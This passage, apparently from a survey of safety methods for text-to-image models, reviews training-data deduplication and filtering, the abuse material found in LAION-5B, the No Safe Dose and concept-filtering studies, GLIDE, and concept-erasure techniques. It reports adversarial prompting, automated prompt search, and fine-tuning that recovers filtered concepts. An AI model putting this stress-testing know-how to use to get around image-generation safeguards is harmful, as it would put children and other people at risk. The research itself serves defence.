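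One remedy is to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates. Finding them by comparing every image with every other would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar images and searched only within each cluster. On a sample, this found 85 per cent of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. Repeating the process with five different clusterings raised the share to 97 per cent.

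Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the safety filters did. OpenAI worried that this would harm the model, since several images of the same clock might help a model learn to tell the time. It trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, and human judges slightly preferred the second.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the 50,000 captions, it found no copies, even after comparing each output with the entire training set. This is strong evidence that ordinary prompts rarely produce copies. If copies occur independently, finding none in 50,000 tries makes a rate above about 6 in 100,000 unlikely. The test did not cover prompts written to extract a training image, and OpenAI cautioned that deduplication does not fully explain why models memorise.

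### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 2

OpenAI kept its dataset private, so outsiders could not check what its filters had missed, but anyone could examine LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion web links with captions, without the images. LAION also built a CLIP-based classifier that gives each image a score from 0 to 1, called p_unsafe, for how likely it is to be sexual.

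Stability AI used this score for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B, filtered with a threshold of 0.1, which it called conservative. Users soon complained that the model was worse at drawing people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company conceded that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the dataset.

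Some users also accused the company of censorship. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that the company had to block either pictures of children or pornography, because a model that could make both was too dangerous. Users could also no longer imitate certain artists. Mostaque attributed this to changes in how the model encodes its input and said the company had not filtered the artists out. Version 2 had a new text encoder, so a user comparing it with version 1 could easily blame the data filter for a change caused by the encoder.

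Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, made by fine-tuning version 2.0 on less strictly filtered data. The threshold was now 0.98, according to the *Stable Diffusion 2.1* model card. OpenAI had this kind of repair in mind when it accepted false positives. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, and said the new filter still removed adult content. At 0.98, however, the filter removed only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly NSFW. LAION later judged by eye that a threshold of 0.45 was needed to remove most NSFW images.

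Thiel (2023), a researcher at Stanford, found in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel combined perceptual and cryptographic hashes with classifiers and a search for similar images, and found many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new candidates that outside organisations then verified. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the links to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada without viewing the images.

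The Observatory concluded that models such as Stable Diffusion had trained directly on this material. Stability AI responded that it had filtered the LAION data before using it, as Axios reported in *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). This defence is fairly plausible for version 2.0, because LAION later found that the vast majority of the matches had scores above 0.99, far above that model's threshold. The defence does not apply to models trained on LAION data with a looser filter or none.

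LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had calculated hashes for its images in early 2023 to guard against tampering (LAION, 2024), so it could compare them with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with Thiel's list, without opening a suspect link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live.

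LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. But this bound applies only to material its partners already knew about. The two organisations' lists together produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the links, nearly half, came only from Thiel's list. One likely reason is that LAION could match only exact copies, whereas Thiel had also searched for altered and unknown images.

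The new dataset comes in two versions. For the standard one, LAION removed images that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious keywords, about 65 million images or 1.1 per cent of the original dataset. For the stricter one, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million, or 3 per cent. LAION explained that no match had scored below 0.95, but it also mentioned 92 samples from Thiel's investigation that had. It concluded that classifiers alone cannot reliably keep abuse material out of web-scale datasets and urged developers to use hash lists as well. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the images LAION removed, but this does not change models already trained on the old data.

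### Licensed images, new captions and added examples

Some developers restrict their data sources instead of cleaning up web data. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, trains only on material the studios supply. According to Portnoff and Simpson, its contracts require the consent of the people shown and a guarantee that nothing illegal is included, and human moderators then review every item. Metaphysic found no abuse material in its data. A company with a narrow product can do this, but reviewing a billion images this way would be impractical. A licence also only determines who may use a picture, as the Mickey Mouse example from CommonCanvas illustrates.

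Developers can also recaption the training images, using a captioning model to replace the text that accompanied each picture on the web. They mostly do this to make the text-to-image model follow prompts better, but it also weakens the association between names and pictures when the new captions omit the names.

A developer can add pictures of groups or subjects that are under-represented in the training data. Unlike reweighting, this gives the model new examples to learn from. The developer can commission photographs or generate synthetic images, though synthetic images may carry over the biases of the model that made them.

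### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

A model trained without any abuse images might still generate them by combining what it learned from lawful ones. Thorn warns in its white paper that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, an ability called compositional generalisation. It recommends that developers of open-source models make their best efforts to keep images of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. Developers then have to choose which of the two to exclude, as Mostaque described in 2022. For models that make people look younger, Thorn recommends excluding adult sexual content altogether.

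The white paper accompanies a set of commitments that Thorn drew up in 2024 with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Eleven companies had signed by the 2025 progress report, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. All the signatories promise to avoid risky sources, to detect, remove and report abuse material in their training data, and to address the risk of combining children with adult content. The commitment to separate the two is narrower. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, for example, makes it only for the company's open-source generation datasets. Thorn does not explain why closed models are exempt, but their developers can at least filter prompts and outputs.

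Separating sexual content from images of children requires reliable detectors for both sexual content and age. Metaphysic told Portnoff and Simpson that its detector for sexual content is about 95 per cent accurate and that its age-estimation tools are generally less accurate. Mistral AI more simply removes all nudity, which also limits how much disturbing material its staff see, but this can miss exploitative images in which children are clothed. Thorn warns that detectors may work better on light-skinned children than on dark-skinned ones, and that excessive filtering can make a model worse at harmless tasks.

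The companies' reports on their progress vary a lot in detail. Google says it uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers, and that in 2025 it found and reported several instances of abuse material before training. Meta says it filters all its research datasets except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with standard protections. OpenAI says little more than that it removes abuse material and other harmful content. Thorn did not audit any of these statements.

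### What Black Forest Labs discloses

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists more than a billion images for its FLUX 3 model. The sources include public datasets, licensed collections, private data from other companies, pictures from users who did not opt out, synthetic images from earlier FLUX models, and images that contractors made for specific purposes. The company used no web crawlers of its own, but its suppliers may have collected pictures from the web.

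Black Forest Labs says only that it uses preprocessing, deduplication and filtering to address illegal content, and refers readers to its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025). The policy adds that the company filters datasets before training with help from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and its own tools. The company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), made under Californian law, is equally general.

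Black Forest Labs was somewhat more specific in February 2026, when it wrote that it filters out several categories of nude and pornographic images as well as known abuse material, partly to stop users from combining lawful features into an unlawful picture. None of these documents gives a threshold, an error rate or the share of images removed. The EU template does not require these figures, and it explicitly lets developers withhold trade secrets. It also excludes AI-written image descriptions from its section on synthetic data, so a developer can recaption an entire dataset without reporting it there. OpenAI's 2022 account remains much more informative about how a developer filters its data.

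## What models trained on filtered data still generate

In 2022 OpenAI compared a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, but it did not publish how often either produced explicit pictures. Two newer studies published figures from similar comparisons. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of unsafe images in the training data, and *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) removed pictures of children. In both studies, filtering made the unwanted pictures harder to obtain, but the filtered models could still produce them.

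### Varying the share of unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues at Black Forest Labs and several German research institutes started with 7.94 million captioned images from public datasets, all generated by other image models, mainly FLUX and Midjourney. They checked the images with LlavaGuard, an open classifier that covers nine categories of harm, including nudity, violence and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 images, or 1.2 per cent, as unsafe.

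They then built seven training sets. One was the original collection, and another left out every flagged picture. For two more, they duplicated unsafe pictures until these made up 5 or 9.6 per cent of the set. The last three were smaller, with 1 million or 100,000 pictures each. They trained the same flow-matching model on each set, with the same frozen text encoder, settings and number of training steps.

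Each model generated pictures for the same 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, with 1,000 for each category of harm. Many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share models and pictures, so they resemble what some real users ask for. The table gives the percentage of pictures that LlavaGuard judged unsafe. The last column is for the same models after further training on safe pictures.

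| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| 7.9 million (original) | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| 8.2 million | 5.0 | 412,000 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 32.2 |
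| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 29.3 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 33.1 |

In the large sets, the unsafe output rate rises from 16.6 to 25.5 per cent as the unsafe share of the training pictures goes from 0 to 5 per cent, and then hardly changes. With the original dataset, 1.2 per cent of the training pictures and 20.6 per cent of the generated ones were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues call this 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because nine tenths of the prompts asked for unsafe content, and most of the 20.6 per cent remained when the researchers removed every flagged picture from the training data.

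They also fitted a curve to the results. If p is the unsafe share in per cent, the predicted unsafe output rate is

16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve starts at 16.6 per cent and levels off at about 27. It is halfway between the two at an unsafe share of 1.2 per cent, the original dataset's share. If the curve is right, a developer gains little by cutting the unsafe share from 10 to 5 per cent and much more by removing the last 1 per cent. But the formula has four adjustable parameters and the seven training sets have only four different shares, so it was almost bound to fit.

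The measured rate of unsafe outputs depends heavily on which classifier is used. For the model trained without flagged images, four classifiers gave rates between 9.2 and 19.3 per cent. With all four, the rate rose as the unsafe share of the training data went from 0 to 1.2 to 5 per cent.

Chance also affects the results. The researchers trained the 0 per cent and 1.2 per cent models five times each, from different random starting points. The filtered versions averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent, and the unfiltered ones between 21.6 and 22.0. Filtering therefore has a real benefit, but a difference of two or three points between single training runs is weak evidence.

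### Share or number

Friedrich and colleagues varied the share and the number of unsafe training images separately to see which affects how often a model generates unsafe images. Sets of 7.9 million and 1 million pictures, both with a 1.2 per cent unsafe share, led to rates of 20.6 and 21.5 per cent, which do not differ significantly even though the larger set contains about eight times as many unsafe images. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of only 1 million, which raised their share, increased the rate to 26.2 per cent. The set of 100,000 pictures did worse than its unsafe share would predict, perhaps because such a small set has too little variety.

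Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 pictures each, or 25.6 million pictures counting repeats. About 310,000 of those are unsafe at a share of 1.2 per cent, and about 2.5 million at 9.6 per cent. The share might therefore matter only because it determines how often the model trains on unsafe pictures.

To test this, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a set with a 0.6 per cent share of unsafe pictures. This exposed it to twice as many unsafe pictures, but the rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. Doubling the share instead added 1.6 points. This supports the idea that the rate depends on the share of unsafe pictures rather than their number, although the test was a single training run and covered only a doubling, whereas the main comparison involves an eightfold difference.

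Removing a given fraction of the unsafe images should help about as much in a large dataset as in a small one. Friedrich and colleagues showed this for datasets of 1 million and 8 million images, but commercial datasets can be more than a hundred times larger.

### Who notices the difference

On harmless prompts, the classifier flagged between 5 and 15 pictures per 1,000 from each model as unsafe, and the rate was unrelated to the training data. Friedrich and colleagues attribute these flags to classifier errors. Neither an ordinary user nor a developer who tests only ordinary prompts would notice whether the training data had been filtered.

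Filtering made a difference only for adversarial prompts. For these, the rate fell from 22.8 per cent with the original data to 18.3 per cent with the filtered data, a reduction of about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35 per cent of the risk from such prompts, but they start from the 28.2 per cent rate for the set to which they had added extra copies of unsafe pictures.

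The effect also differs between categories. The table shows six of the nine, with the share of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each category:

| Category | Share of unsafe images in the original data | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
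| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Of the unsafe content a model generates, nudity and sexual content depend most on the training data. Weapons and drugs make up more than a third of the unsafe training images, but removing those images has little effect on what the model generates. One likely reason is that a model can learn what a knife looks like from a picture of a kitchen. A developer with a limited budget for filtering should therefore not choose which category to filter first by frequency alone.

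Across all seven datasets, the rates of hate and self-harm images that models generated showed no clear relation to the share of unsafe images in the training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that image filtering does less against these categories because they depend more on context than on specific visual knowledge. This is plausible for hate, since the same drawing can be mocking or affectionate. The evidence on self-harm is thin because the original data contained only about 200 such images, so removing them was unlikely to have much effect. The self-harm rate did rise when the researchers added many copies of these images.

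Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The FID on COCO captions was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one, and the CLIP scores were 0.261 and 0.260. ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, was also nearly the same. But this filter removed only 1.2 per cent of the pictures, so the results are much weaker evidence about a filter like the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which removed so many pictures of people that users complained.

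### Why some unsafe pictures remain at zero

Friedrich and colleagues have changed their explanation of the 16.6 per cent that remains after filtering. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, they attributed it to the frozen text encoder, which had learned unsafe associations from its own web data. They called the remaining rate irreducible and described filtering as "scale-invariant" above a minimum dataset size. In the revised version, they attribute the remaining rate to the generative network instead, and limit the claim about scale to a fixed amount of training and the sizes they tested.

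The original evidence for blaming the encoder came from replacing it. The researchers retrained the model with CLIP and with its safer variant, Safe-CLIP:

| Text encoder | Unfiltered data (1.2% unsafe) | Filtered data (0%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering the training data reduced the share of unsafe images by 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points with every encoder. Switching from CLIP to Safe-CLIP reduced it more, by 5.1 to 5.5 points. With both measures, 9.6 per cent of images were still unsafe, down from 20.6 per cent.

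For the revised version, the researchers tested other explanations. One was that LlavaGuard had missed unsafe pictures, so they built a stricter training set that excluded every picture flagged by any of four classifiers. This removed another 14.7 per cent of the data, but the unsafe output rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. Part of that fall could be chance, given how much the filtered model's rate varied between training runs. In a second comparison, with 769,000 pictures in each set, the rate was 13.8 per cent with the stricter filter and 15.3 per cent with the ordinary one. Missed pictures therefore probably explain a small part of the remaining rate, unless all four classifiers miss the same ones.

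The synthetic training pictures were another possible cause. The researchers trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged, and the rate rose to 23.1 per cent. This was higher than the rate for unfiltered synthetic data, so the source of the pictures mattered more than filtering. The reason is unclear, but real photographs differ from synthetic ones in subject, realism and variety, and any of these could affect what a model learns or how the classifier judges its output.

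Finally, they looked for unsafe meaning inside the text encoder. They averaged the encoder's vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed it from the vectors while generating pictures. This did not lower the rate, which went from 15.6 to 16.8 per cent. The result rules out only the simplest version of the encoder explanation, because the unsafe meaning could be spread over many directions.

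Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generative network can produce unsafe pictures by combining parts that are individually safe. They infer this mostly by ruling out alternatives and have not observed the network doing it. The explanation is still reasonable, and the stricter filter and the real photographs make it stronger than it was in the first version.

Whether the filtered model generates an unsafe picture also depends on the random starting noise. The model generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. For 57 per cent of the prompts, none of the pictures were unsafe, and for 2 per cent, all of them were. The other 40 per cent or so produced a mix of safe and unsafe pictures.

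### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

To test whether filtering still helps after later training, Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 high-quality pictures, which all four classifiers had judged safe. Every model became less safe, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The filtered model went from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, worse than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning.

Friedrich and colleagues note that filtering still helped, since the models with 0 and 9.6 per cent unsafe data still differed by 6.9 points. Compared with the model trained on the original data, the model trained without the flagged images had a rate 4.1 points lower before fine-tuning, but only 1.3 points lower afterwards.

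The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes the model better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. A classifier that detects nudity in a clear picture may miss it in a blurred or distorted one. If so, the knowledge that filtering missed was already in the model before fine-tuning, which only made it more visible.

Damage to the model from such long training on so few pictures is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase. In a later test with Safe-CLIP, the full training schedule did produce distorted pictures that the classifier wrongly flagged. But with a twentieth of the training steps, the rate still rose by 8.7 points for the default model and 9.4 points for the Safe-CLIP model. The Safe-CLIP model remained safer, at 18.6 per cent against 24.5 per cent for the default model.

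A developer who has filtered the pre-training data should therefore measure safety again after every later training stage, even when the new data is harmless. Friedrich and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, which developers now also commonly use.

### Are newer models safer?

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Newer models tended to produce unsafe pictures more often, with the rate rising about 6 percentage points a year. The rate rose most steeply for hate and self-harm and stayed roughly flat for nudity.

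They offer several explanations. Newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, which raises the measured rate even if the developer has done nothing differently. Model size is probably not the reason, since tripling the size of their own model hardly changed its rate. Developers also have different policies, so a company that concentrates on illegal content may succeed at that and still score badly on a test that counts weapons and disasters. The flat trend for nudity is consistent with many developers filtering sexual images and little else. Without knowing the training data, nobody can say how much each factor contributes.

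An earlier study, *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite trend. It compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,334 prompts, with ten pictures for each prompt. The average share of unsafe pictures fell from 20.9 per cent for version 1.5 to 14.4 per cent for version 2.1 and 11.3 per cent for the later model SDXL. The researchers attribute the fall to filtering of the training data. Filtering probably explains part of the fall for version 2.1, but that version also had a new text encoder, and the developers did not disclose how they filtered the data for SDXL.

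The two trends are compatible. Most of Wu and colleagues' prompts were sexual, the category developers had worked hardest on, whereas Friedrich and colleagues spread their prompts evenly over nine categories and included many more recent models. Even for sexual content, the improvement was incomplete, because version 2.1 still generated nude figures for some prompts about art. In her doctoral thesis, *Emerging Data-Centric Risks Across the AI Lifecycle*, Wu (2025) judges the same results more cautiously and writes that safety problems "remain under-addressed".

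### Why deleting illegal images is not enough

Compositional generalisation, the ability Thorn warns about, is also a large part of what makes text-to-image models useful. For example, *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) includes a picture of a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat, which a model can draw without having trained on a photograph of that exact scene.

Creţu and colleagues point out that the US definition of child sexual abuse material requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model can learn each from lawful images and combine them, so deleting illegal images from the training data is not enough. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove all images of people under 18, all sexually explicit images, or both.

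Creţu and colleagues tested this approach, which Thorn also recommends, by removing images of children from the training data. They chose to filter out children rather than sexual conduct because sexual conduct is harder to define, and a vague definition makes a filter unreliable. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, including people shown in paintings or only partly visible.

### How many pictures of children a filter misses

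A filter can only remove the pictures of children that it detects. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The best caption-only method detected 58.8 per cent of the pictures with children, and the best image-only method detected 87.9 per cent.

The best detector combined both methods, asking a vision-language model whether the picture showed a child and searching the caption for several hundred words. It found 93.9 per cent of the children but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. On a second collection, LAION-Face, the best combination found 92.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 13.3 per cent.

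About 7 per cent of the pictures in CC3M show children. If the same rates held in a dataset of a billion pictures, 70 million would show children, and the best detector would find almost 66 million of them and miss about 4.3 million. The detector removed 27.2 per cent of all pictures in CC3M, so it would delete 272 million from the larger dataset. Roughly 206 million of those, a fifth of the dataset, would show no child.

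Better detection is also expensive. Creţu and colleagues estimate that checking a dataset the size of LAION's English-language collection one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Developers can shorten this by running many machines at once, but they have to pay for them. Creţu and colleagues could not afford the best method for LAION-Face, so they used one that found 87.3 per cent of the children.

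### What the filtered models still produced

Creţu and colleagues trained models with the design of Stable Diffusion 1 on CC3M, which has 2.3 million pictures, and LAION-Face, which has 34 million. They used each collection once in full and once filtered. They estimate that the filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

Nobody can lawfully test whether these models generate child sexual abuse material, so the researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Like abuse material, these pictures combine a child with a second element that changes how the person looks. The researchers filtered images of children out of the training data but kept images of glasses. Human raters then judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

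The researchers measured how many attempts a user needs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The filtered models took 12 attempts for CC3M and 9 for LAION-Face, so roughly a quarter of attempts succeeded. When a program searched for better prompts, the numbers fell to 9 and 7, only a few more than with the unfiltered models. Generating a picture takes seconds, so such a small difference would not stop a determined person.

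Filtering had a clearer effect on the apparent age of the people shown. In the pictures that raters accepted as showing a child, the average estimated age was between 7 and 8 years for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. One possible reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than younger children, leaving more teenagers in the data. Another is that the models draw young-looking adults. The shift changes what the models can easily produce, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

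Fine-tuning the filtered models removed most of this protection. With CC3M, the fine-tuned model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and with LAION-Face it needed no more. The apparent age also dropped again, to about 11 and 10. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to the appearance of particular people. These results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

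A better detector would not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so no picture of it could have been in the training data. Prompts alone never produced the character. After fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 attempts.

The prompts in this test failed, which is encouraging for closed models because it suggests that a concept's complete absence from the training data can protect against prompting. The result may not extend to children, because an invented character with an unusual design is harder to describe in other words. Children resemble adults, and a model that has learned about adults, sizes and ages has already learned much of what is needed to generate images of children.

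### How far the stand-in and the small scale can be trusted

Glasses are a small addition to a face, and web collections contain many pictures of people wearing them. Sexual abuse material differs from an ordinary picture in far more ways, so that combination might be harder for a model to generate. If so, Creţu and colleagues underestimated the benefit of filtering. Their test also covers only pictures with a visible face. They acknowledge that they cannot check how well glasses work as a stand-in, because the necessary experiment would be illegal.

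The study also tests only one possible filter. Glasses remained in the training data throughout, as adult sexual content would if a developer removed only images of children. If a developer removed both, the model would see neither part of the combination except in images the filters missed. The researchers did not combine filtering with checks on prompts and outputs, as a closed service would. Each extra attempt gives those checks another chance to catch the user, so even a small increase in the number of attempts needed could matter more with checks than without them.

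It is also uncertain how well these results apply at commercial scale. The researchers trained on far fewer pictures than commercial developers use. They expect filtering to work less well for larger models, because larger models are better at combining concepts and the same detector misses more children in a larger dataset. The number of attempts was lower for LAION-Face, which they see as support for this.

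Their first reason is convincing, but the second fits poorly with Friedrich and colleagues' finding that the share of unwanted pictures matters more than their number. Results from LAION-Face cannot show which matters more, because after filtering it had both a higher number and a higher share of pictures of children than CC3M (about 2 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent). LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, which makes it a better source for learning to draw people of any age.

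### Damage to related concepts

Removing images of children from the training data also removes much of what appears alongside them. Creţu and colleagues tested this with the prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman". The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating playgrounds, while the filtered CC3M model was not. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces on a playground belong to children. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

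Both filtered models generated older women for the prompt "mother". The LAION-Face model also generated mothers and women more often as paintings or in other artistic styles. The filter made the task easier in some respects, because a model trained on few images of mothers with children has simpler images to learn.

Switching to a detector with fewer false positives solved two of the problems with LAION-Face but caused new ones with CC3M, where the model had trouble with playgrounds. False positives therefore cause only part of the damage, and some comes from removing images of children at all.

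A standard quality measure, similar in purpose to FID, showed no significant change in most comparisons. *No Safe Dose* reports a stable FID but no tests of individual related concepts, so similar damage could have gone undetected.

### GLIDE and the removal of all people

A much broader filter did work against adversarial prompts. Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to release a small version of their model GLIDE without making it easy to produce fake pictures of people. They removed every training image in which their filter detected a person, along with many violent images and some hate symbols. They tested the model with adversarial prompts and found no recognisable pictures of humans.

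Removing people succeeded where removing children did not for several reasons. People are easier to detect than children because the detector does not have to estimate anyone's age. A model trained without images of people also has no similar concept to build on, whereas one trained without images of children can still build on images of adults. GLIDE was also a small, early model. Nichol and colleagues published no success rate comparable with the later study's, so the contrast supports only the general conclusion that removing a broad concept with no close neighbours protects better than removing a narrow one.

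The filtered model could not draw people, so few customers would want it. It was also worse than a model of the same size trained on the full data at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It still reflected stereotypes, drawing more pink toys for girls than for boys. Filtering out one concept can therefore weaken other abilities and leave other problems in place.

Other components could also bring back some of what the filter removed. When Nichol and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data to steer the filtered GLIDE, the two models together produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images. The same CLIP model produced images of about the same quality with another publicly available image model, so releasing GLIDE added little to this risk.

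OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The change gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women. OpenAI could also check prompts and outputs for DALL·E 3, because it offers the model only as a service.

OpenAI could not control how others used the GLIDE weights after it released them. Developers using computing power donated to LAION trained the filtered model further on general collections of captioned photographs to make *laionide*. They compared it with the original using a prompt for people walking with umbrellas in the rain.

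## How a trained model's weights are changed to remove a concept

Unlike filtering, concept erasure starts from the finished model. The developer names a concept, chooses what the model should draw instead, and changes the weights until a prompt for the first produces the second. Kim and Qi write the general objective for fine-tuning as

loss = ‖ε̂(zₜ, c_erase) − ε̂₀(zₜ, c_target)‖²

where ε̂ is the noise prediction of the model being edited and ε̂₀ is that of a frozen copy of the original. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the target, which weights they change, and whether they find the new weights by training or by solving an equation. Many need only words as input, because the original model can generate any pictures the training requires.

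### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later methods build on. ESD's only input is a short description of the concept to remove, such as "nudity" or an artist's name.

The aim is a model that generates an image x with probability

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

Here P₀(x) is the probability under the original model, P₀(c | x) is the probability that the image shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Images that clearly show the concept become less likely relative to the rest. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image gives

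∇log P(x) = ∇log P₀(x) − η · ∇log P₀(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, P₀(c | x) = P₀(x | c) · P₀(c) / P₀(x). Since P₀(c) does not depend on the image, the last gradient equals ∇log P₀(x | c) − ∇log P₀(x). A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient, up to a negative factor, so each gradient can give way to the matching prediction:

target = ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅) − η · (ε̂₀(zₜ, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅))

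This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with the guidance scale set to −η. If the original network predicts 0.2 for one value in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the target at η = 1 is 0.1. If the edited model learns this target and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, the sampler computes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55 at the usual guidance scale of 7.5. The original model would give 0.95. Guidance therefore pushes the picture away from the prompted concept instead of toward it.

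In each training step, the edited model partly generates a picture from the concept's name. The frozen model then makes its two predictions for the unfinished picture, and training moves the edited model's prediction towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

The choice of layers determines how broadly a concept is erased. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which makes it suitable for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u changes all the other layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that lead to nude pictures never use the word. When they used it on Van Gogh, it also removed parts of that style from other artists' pictures.

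Thirteen people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Real works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, imitations by the unedited model 3.21, and pictures from the ESD-x models 1.12. Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. A classifier recognised the erased object in 13 per cent of pictures on average, down from 78 per cent, but it still recognised 54 per cent of the churches. In some cases the model still drew the church building but left out the crosses. A larger η erases more but also does more damage to unrelated concepts. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83 to 92 per cent and the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7 to 34 per cent.

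### Mapping a concept to a chosen replacement

ESD's target steers the model away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for often turning erased concepts into completely unrelated ones. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that the negative target may also explain why ESD does not fully remove nudity, since other methods based on negative guidance had the same difficulty.

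Concept ablation instead lets the developer choose a replacement, called the anchor. To erase a target concept such as Grumpy Cat, the developer trains the model to respond to that name as it would to a more general kind of cat. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the pictures for the anchor and those for the target. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve whose width is the same for both prompts, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the centres. The objective therefore becomes the squared difference between two noise predictions, as in Kim and Qi's formula.

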